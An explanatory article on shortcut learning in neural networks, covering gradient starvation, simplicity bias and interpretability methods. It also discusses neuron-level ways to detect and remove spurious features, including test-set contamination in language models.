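| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 24% |
| 25,000 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 53% |

After the first step, the model gets 95% of the examples right. It then gets every exception wrong until about step 23,000.

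By step 5,000, the model gives the wrong label a probability of only about 4.5% on an ordinary example, mostly because of the shortcut. Each ordinary example now pushes the core weight about a tenth as hard as it did at the start. The exceptions' share of the push on the core weight has risen from 5% to half. Without the shortcut in the data, the core weight would have reached 1.5 by now instead of 0.7.

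This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In this example, it only delays learning the core feature. With enough steps, the shortcut's weight settles at (ln 19)/6, or about 0.49, while the core weight keeps growing. But if training stops at step 10,000, when accuracy is 95%, the model gives the wrong answer whenever the shortcut does.

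### When more training doesn't help

If the shortcut matched the label in every training example, the updates to the two weights would always be in the ratio 3 to 1, and so would the weights themselves. The shortcut would then contribute nine times as much to the output as the core feature, however long training lasted.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows something similar in a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons. The network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, the Adam optimiser and several standard regularisers didn't change this. The paper also proves that when two features overlap in the training examples, strengthening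 the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers only networks in the lazy regime, whose hidden neurons barely change during training.

Training examples that contradict the shortcut don't always stop a model from relying on it, because the model can memorise them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear model much like the one above. The shortcut had size 10 and matched the label 90% of the time, while the core feature had size 1 and always matched it. They also gave the model 298 inputs of random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

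When a linear model can fit every example, gradient descent on this loss approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A shortcut of size 10 provides that margin on ordinary examples with a weight of only 0.1, whereas the core feature needs a weight of 1. The model can then use the noise inputs to fit the exceptions. Suppose there are 10 exceptions and 300 noise inputs, and the model's noise weights are the sum of the exceptions' noise values, each multiplied by its label. These weights raise the margin of each exception by about 300 units on average. They change the margins of other examples by only about 55 units in either direction, averaging zero. A small multiple of these weights can therefore correct the exceptions with little effect on other examples. It doesn't help with new exceptions, because their noise is different.

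Puli and colleagues proved that the trained model depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise inputs. They also designed loss functions that stop rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold. These losses reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks without using shortcut labels during training. This is good evidence that the usual loss, and not just the data, contributes to shortcut learning.

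### Easy features and predictive features

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than its size. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily the network can extract it. The tendency to favour easily extracted features is often called simplicity bias.

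In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties perfectly predicted the label. The networks' representations favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. A simple classifier reading an untrained network's activations could also identify colour most easily and texture least easily, so the preference was predictable before training. Training sometimes made the neglected property harder to identify from the activations than it had been before. In other experiments, an easy feature that predicted the label only weakly could suppress a harder one that predicted it better.

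Hermann and colleagues then varied availability and predictivity separately. In one test, the core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. Networks with ReLU neurons relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models.

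That last result can be reconciled with the worked example, which is linear. The example's bias was temporary because making a feature larger speeds up its learning without making it a better predictor. The linear model of Puli and colleagues kept its bias because it could fit the exceptions using noise.

Hermann and colleagues support the difference with a proof about very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. Each feature has a signal size, a, and a predictivity, μ, which is how many standard deviations the feature's average lies from zero for each class. By their measure, a linear network is always equally sensitive to both features, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a·μ. Features that are right 90% and 85% of the time have μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so a ReLU network is more sensitive to the 85% feature, the shortcut, once its signal is more than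 about 1.24 times as large as the other's. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it relies on an approximation to the ReLU network.

In pictures, the area a feature covers can act as its size. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable predictor. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. So networks may favour backgrounds partly because backgrounds fill more of the picture.

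A shortcut's availability is hard to separate completely from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with this correlation. On a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the paper's availability measure also missed the one that the network learned later.

An easy feature can account for much more of the variation in a layer than a harder one that the network uses equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists, yet the easy property accounted for much more of the variation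 in the last hidden layer. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the networks were trained on the hard property first. A shortcut may therefore affect the output less, and a core feature more, than their shares of a layer's variation suggest.

### A proof for a network that learns features

Most of the proofs above concern linear models or the lazy regime. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden neurons do change during training.

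The input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone gives any information about the label, so XOR is a harder feature than any single entry. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

At the start of training, each neuron has small random weights. The push on its shortcut weight depends mainly on how often the shortcut is right, so it is substantial from the first step. The push towards XOR depends on how much the neuron already points in that direction, so it starts very small when d is large. Both parts of the neuron then grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut has a head start of about √d, and the network soon relies on the shortcut alone. As the margins on ordinary examples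 then become large, the push towards XOR shrinks exponentially, which is another case of gradient starvation.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut still dominates after training that would have been enough to learn XOR if the shortcut had been absent. At that point, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as d grows. The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as d grows.

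For a fixed share of exceptions, they have simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. If the shortcut is the only thing the neuron has learned, its margin stops growing at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), where the pushes from ordinary examples and exceptions cancel. The XOR part then catches up with the shortcut after a time

τ = ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ)

where w₀ is the initial strength of the XOR part and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.001, this takes about 27 units if 5% of examples are exceptions, 84 if 1% are, and 571 if 0.1% are. Rare exceptions therefore make the delay much longer, and if they are rare enough, training will end first.

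In simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. It also kept the shortcut, so a network that passes a test on exceptions can still contain neurons that respond to the shortcut.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a starved core feature is weak but present, it should be recoverable. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tried this in 2022 with a method called deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This restored accuracy on the groups where the shortcut fails, such as water birds on land.

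The worked example shows why the choice of data matters. If the shortcut matches the label only half the time, the initial push on its weight is ½ × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, while the push on the core weight is still 0.5. The last layer will therefore use the core feature if the frozen layers provide it. The method's success shows that they did, and that much of the original failure came from how the last layer weighted the features.

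Retraining the last layer shows what information is available there, but not that the network learned the core feature from the biased data. Hermann and Lampinen could read shape and texture from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A network that starts from ImageNet weights also already has features that help to recognise birds.

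### Which layers contain the shortcut?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how each part of a network contributes to the damage from a shortcut. They divided networks into six blocks, the last being the final layer. They trained some blocks on data with a shortcut (skewed data) and others on data without one (clean data), and kept the rest of the training the same.

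Their results for a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, where the background matched the bird in nearly all the skewed examples, imply these error rates on clean test images:

| First five blocks trained on | Last layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | About 2.2% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | About 7.5% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2% |

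A last layer trained on skewed data adds almost no error unless the earlier blocks have also learned to represent the background in a form it can use. Training only the last layer on clean data removes about two-thirds of the extra error, much as in deep feature reweighting. The remaining third shows that the earlier blocks have also become worse at providing the core feature.

Tsoy and Konstantinov call the first effect spurious feature encoding and the second core feature forgetting, and conclude that encoding happens mainly in earlier blocks and forgetting in later ones. When they added blocks one after another, the last layer accounted for 67–88% of the forgetting across three datasets and four network designs. "Forgetting" is a misleading name for this share. The error disappears when the last layer is trained on clean data, so the layer before it must still contain the information that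 the last layer fails to use.

Where a network encodes a shortcut depends on the shortcut. In one dataset, each picture had a handwritten digit blended into its corner as a strong watermark. A small vision transformer did about 80% of its encoding of this watermark in the second and third blocks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the shortcut was a correlation between gender and hair colour. All four designs did about 60% of their encoding of it in the fifth block. Network Dissection found a similar order, with simple patterns in early layers and objects in later ones.

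No single block explained a shortcut. For the watermark in ResNet-18, the blocks' separate contributions added up to 144% for encoding but only 11% for forgetting. The blocks adapt to one another during training, so the effect of changing one depends on the rest. Someone looking for a shortcut therefore can't assume that it sits in a particular layer, or in only one.

### Are there separate shortcut neurons?

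A shortcut spread over several layers could still have its own neurons in each layer. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) assume that a network's neurons divide into core and shortcut neurons, which form two subnetworks that compete during training. Their theory predicts that training on all the data at once strengthens the shortcut subnetwork, while training on small random batches favours the core one.

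They tested the assumption on a network trained to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. In 90% of the pictures, the digit's colour also indicated the answer. After training, they froze the network and retrained its last layer twice, once to identify the digit group and once to identify the colour. A penalty on the size of the new weights encouraged each version to use few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit version used neurons 1, 10 and 27, and the colour version used only neuron 14.

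This is weak evidence for separate subnetworks, because the penalty favours such a result. If ten neurons respond to colour in the same way, but one responds slightly more strongly, the classifier with the lowest penalty uses only that neuron, and the other nine seem unrelated to colour. The experiment also covers only one layer of one small network. The evidence for the theory's prediction about batches is also weak. The network scored 97.1% when it trained on all the data at once and 98.1% when it trained in batches of 128, and both scores come from test data with the same link between colour and answer as the training data.

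LaBonte and Muthukumar provide more direct evidence by plotting the weights of every hidden neuron in their simulations. When the network learned both features, neurons with a large XOR component had a small shortcut component, and vice versa. But these networks had only ten neurons, and the shortcut was a single entry of the input. In a photograph, the background is spread over thousands of pixels, and a layer with more features than neurons may have to mix it with other features in the same neuron.

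Neither study changed the neurons to see what happened. A simple experiment on the coloured digits would be to set neuron 14 to its average, leave the original last layer alone, and test the network on digits in the wrong colour. If neuron 14 carries the shortcut, the network should make fewer mistakes on those pictures and still recognise digits whose colour gives no clue.

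## Can looking at neurons expose a shortcut and remove it?

Testing neuron 14 on digits in the wrong colour would be easy because the researchers chose the colours. But in an ordinary dataset, nobody has a list of the shortcuts to test. If neurons have meanings that people can identify, someone inspecting them might find a shortcut before it causes mistakes, and switching off the neurons that respond to it might remove it.

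### Tracing an answer back to its cause

Researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and participants overlooked this for many years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed that one classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse picture lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around him.

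This classifier was an older kind of model, not a neural network. A network tested on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag had almost no effect on it. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, recognising them partly by the borders added to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, these borders were mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected the network's heatmaps by eye, and found it only when they sorted the heatmaps into clusters.

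The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a class and divides it among the neurons that produced it. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, it passes this much back to neuron i in the previous layer:

(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is neuron i's activation times the weight connecting it to j, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all of j's inputs. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. Repeating this layer by layer back to the pixels gives the heatmap.

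A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what the network detects there. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) addressed this by keeping only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel. To identify what the channel detects, they collected the pictures in which it was most relevant, rather than most active.

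Researchers looked for a shortcut in VGG-16 using a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. Several channels responded to the watermark, and the network mostly used them to detect writing. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and found that these channels helped the network recognise the safe, but that it could still do so without them. One of them, channel 361, also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, so the researchers had used a single picture to find a shortcut shared by several classes.

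### Inspecting the neurons behind each class

Tracing works only if someone happens to choose a picture that contains the shortcut. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched class by class instead. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks tend to be easier to read. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, multiply each neuron's average activation on pictures assigned to that class by its weight to the class. Keep the five neurons with the largest products, out of 2,048.
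2. Show five crowdworkers the pictures that most activate each neuron, with heatmaps and with versions altered to activate it more strongly.
3. Ask whether the neuron responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers choose the main object, call the neuron core for that class. Otherwise, call it spurious.
4. Take the 65 pictures of the class that most activate the neuron, add noise to the region its heatmap highlights, and measure how much accuracy falls.

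Singla and Feizi applied this to 232 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs spurious, in 93 classes. For the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 of them.

An ordinary ResNet-50 classified drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. In the fourth step, adding noise to any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to any one of the core regions, such as the head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

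The network clearly relies on the drakes' surroundings, but it may also use the bird. The noise covered only one core region at a time, so the network may have used the body when the head was noisy. When Singla and Feizi combined the regions of each kind, noise on core regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on spurious regions did.

The labelled neurons also came from a different network than the networks whose accuracy the researchers measured. The researchers used these neurons to find the water in each picture and didn't alter them. The experiment is therefore evidence that ordinary networks rely on the cue, but it doesn't show which of their neurons are involved.

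### Pictures that contain only the cue

Relying on context isn't always harmful, since people also use it to recognise things. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature harmful only if it is enough to make the network predict the class when the object is absent.

They looked at mixtures of neurons. For each class, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its weight for that class, which gives the neuron's contribution to the class score. They used principal component analysis to find the mixtures along which these contributions varied most between training pictures. One person inspected ten mixtures for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the results. The two agreed on 322 spurious mixtures in 233 classes.

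The researchers then searched 9 million other photographs, and in some cases Flickr, for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird", even when bees were on the feeder and "bee" was an available class. They also labelled graffiti as "freight car" and plants as "koala", and they often labelled fountains with a water jet as "fireboat".

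These are real photographs, so added noise can't have caused the mistakes. But Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that several classifiers had got wrong, so the results show that the cue can be sufficient but not how often it is.

The five-neuron method had missed the feeder. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and averaging over the class can hide a cue that is strong but uncommon. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the class score on every picture, while another adds 5 on 15% of pictures and nothing on the rest. The second averages only 0.75, so it ranks below the first by average contribution, but it ranks above the first by how much its contribution varies.

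The five-neuron search still found more spurious features overall, partly because its criteria were looser. But it missed the feeder, the graffiti and the koala's plants, so a class may have a shortcut even if none is known.

### Removing a cue from an image classifier

Switching off every neuron that responds to a shortcut can damage the network. Channel 361 detects watermarks, but the network also uses it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the network only for classes where the channel is misleading.

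Neuhaus and colleagues made a correction of this kind. If αₗ is the contribution of spurious mixture l to the score f for a class, the new score is

f − Σₗ max(αₗ, 0)

The mixture can no longer count in favour of that class, but other classes can still use its neurons. The change requires no retraining, and the researchers found a way to transfer it to other networks.

To measure the correction's effect, they calculated how often a real picture of a class received a higher probability for that class than a picture with only the cue. A perfect classifier scores 1. The correction raised the score of the network they had inspected from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Stronger networks improved less. One vision transformer rose from 0.850 to 0.859, and another, pretrained on a larger dataset, from 0.917 to 0.925. The correction takes little effort and barely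 reduces accuracy, but most of the reliance on these cues remains.

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer. It doesn't require anyone to interpret the neurons, but it needs examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer. Removing neurons by hand relies instead on a person's judgement about which neurons encode the shortcut.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

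In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether human judgement could be enough to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

Their method, SHIFT, uses dictionaries from sparse autoencoders to find the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. The researchers looked at the text that activated each of the 67 features it found and at the tokens each one affected, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They set these to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the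 person's gender, which should be about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

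With retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. This is the best evidence here that inspecting a network's internal features can help remove a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that someone could find an unknown shortcut this way, because the researchers had built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem.

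They also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The 55 neurons in the table are the ones most responsible for the gender shortcut, according to a search that used balanced labels. Removing them worked much less well than removing dictionary features.

That comparison is unfair to MLP neurons, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single axis in the residual stream or in the output of an attention block or MLP, and those axes are nearly arbitrary. A fairer test would repeat SHIFT in a newer model with the activations that Arora and colleagues used, which are taken before the MLP's down-projection.

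*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task on three language models with a faster way of choosing features. This method used fewer features than SHIFT and roughly matched its accuracy, slightly exceeding it in some cases. These were also dictionary features, so the result doesn't show whether looking at neurons can expose and remove a shortcut.

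### Shortcut neurons in language models

A language model can also take a shortcut on a test by memorising the questions. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible. They trained some copies of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on data that included half the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and other copies on data without those questions.

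They first looked for neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds of copy. They then replaced blocks of 512 neighbouring neurons' activations with those of the original model and scored each block by

(accuracy lost by the contaminated copy) + 1 − (accuracy lost by the clean copy)

A neuron scores high if replacing its activation removes the contaminated copy's advantage without harming the clean copy. The researchers selected the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons, 1.4% of those in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the model's accuracy on the leaked questions before and after they replaced these neurons' activations.

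| Extra training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K's training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |

Across both models, the contaminated copies lost 37% of their accuracy on average, while the clean copies' accuracy changed by about 3%. The same neurons also worked for copies contaminated with other mathematics tests.

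The evidence doesn't fully support the name "shortcut neurons". Restoring the original model's activations where training changed them most should undo some of what training taught, whether memorised answers or real skill. The copy trained on GSM8K's training questions hadn't seen the test, yet it lost 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the format of the questions, but some of it could be mathematical ability. The method also scores whole blocks, so it can't show which neurons within a block matter.

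Removing a shortcut doesn't require knowing what each neuron responds to. Comparing two models was enough to choose these neurons. *NeuronTune* (2025) also selects neurons by a rule. It proves, in a simplified linear model, that the neurons to suppress are those that still use the shortcut after its usual link with the core feature has broken.

### Shortcuts that survive

Removing one neuron seldom removes a shortcut. Several channels detected the watermark on the safe, and SHIFT removed 55 features. After Marks and colleagues removed the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender shortcut, the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time. Some shortcuts may be more concentrated. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes what it calls spurious memorisation to a very small set of critical neurons. Tsoy and Konstantinov found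 that a shortcut's location varies with the dataset and the network's design, so they recommend choosing which layers to treat case by case.

People can also miss a shortcut by labelling a neuron with the core object when it responds to something that accompanies that object. Singla and Feizi describe a neuron whose heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. From the heatmap alone, someone could reasonably have labelled the neuron "cougar" and marked it as core. But when they altered the picture to activate the neuron more strongly, they saw that it responded to the wires. Pictures of cougars without wires, and of wires without cougars, would test this directly.

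Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss shortcuts such as gender, which have no location for a heatmap to highlight. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) used feature visualization to look for shortcuts in image classifiers. The results were encouraging for ordinary images, but he found the method insufficient for medical ones, where a classifier's accuracy could rise while its visualizations became harder to interpret.

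### Do people notice?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Some of the classifiers relied on a cue that the researchers had planted. Adding this cue to pictures of other breeds changed more than 85% of the answers to the breed associated with it. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the classifier's answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The researchers told only half of the groups about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on one:

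| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but the only people who clearly rejected the classifier were those who knew about the shortcut and saw concept scores. Concept scores require someone to name the concept in advance, so they can't reveal a cue nobody has thought of. In separate tests, when a classifier relied on the cue, heatmaps of pictures without it gave little sign of this. Heatmaps of pictures with the cue often highlighted it even when the classifier ignored it. None of the methods reliably detected a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

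Achtibat and colleagues had better results with concept relevance propagation, but they told participants which cue to look for, a black border around the picture. Participants recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border affected the model's answer and 72.6% of those in which it did not. If the border affected the answer in one case in ten, participants would be right only about 27% of the time when they said it did.

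Neither study showed people written labels for neurons. A label such as "hospital tag" might be harder to overlook than a bright patch on a heatmap, but someone would still have to read it among thousands of others and realise it was a problem. The people who found the bird feeder and the graffiti knew to look for shortcuts, and the method had reduced 2,048 possible mixtures to ten per class.

### A clear label and a reliable neuron

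Suppose a neuron responds to every bird feeder and to nothing else. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures of hummingbirds, of which roughly 195 show a feeder, and no other class contains one. Every training image that activates the neuron is therefore a picture of a hummingbird. But if a camera is pointed at a feeder where a hummingbird appears in only one photograph out of 20, treating the neuron's activation as evidence for a hummingbird will be misleading 95% of the time, even though "bird feeder" still accurately describes what the neuron responds to.

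A neuron's label describes what in the input activates it. The neuron's reliability as a guide to the answer also depends on how often feeders and birds appear together, which can change even if the network doesn't. The same neuron can be valid for one class and misleading for another, as channel 361 is for spider webs and safes, respectively. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, argue that spuriousness is subjective and a matter of degree, and they propose a correction whose strength the user can adjust.

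A feature can also be valid without an everyday name, as with the waves networks use for modular addition. A clear label is still useful, because people can compare it with what they know about the task. A doctor who learns that a pneumonia detector has a neuron that responds to a hospital's metal token can ask whether the detector uses it and whether other hospitals have the same token. If the neuron responds to a pattern nobody can name, the doctor would have to test the detector on X-rays from other hospitals.
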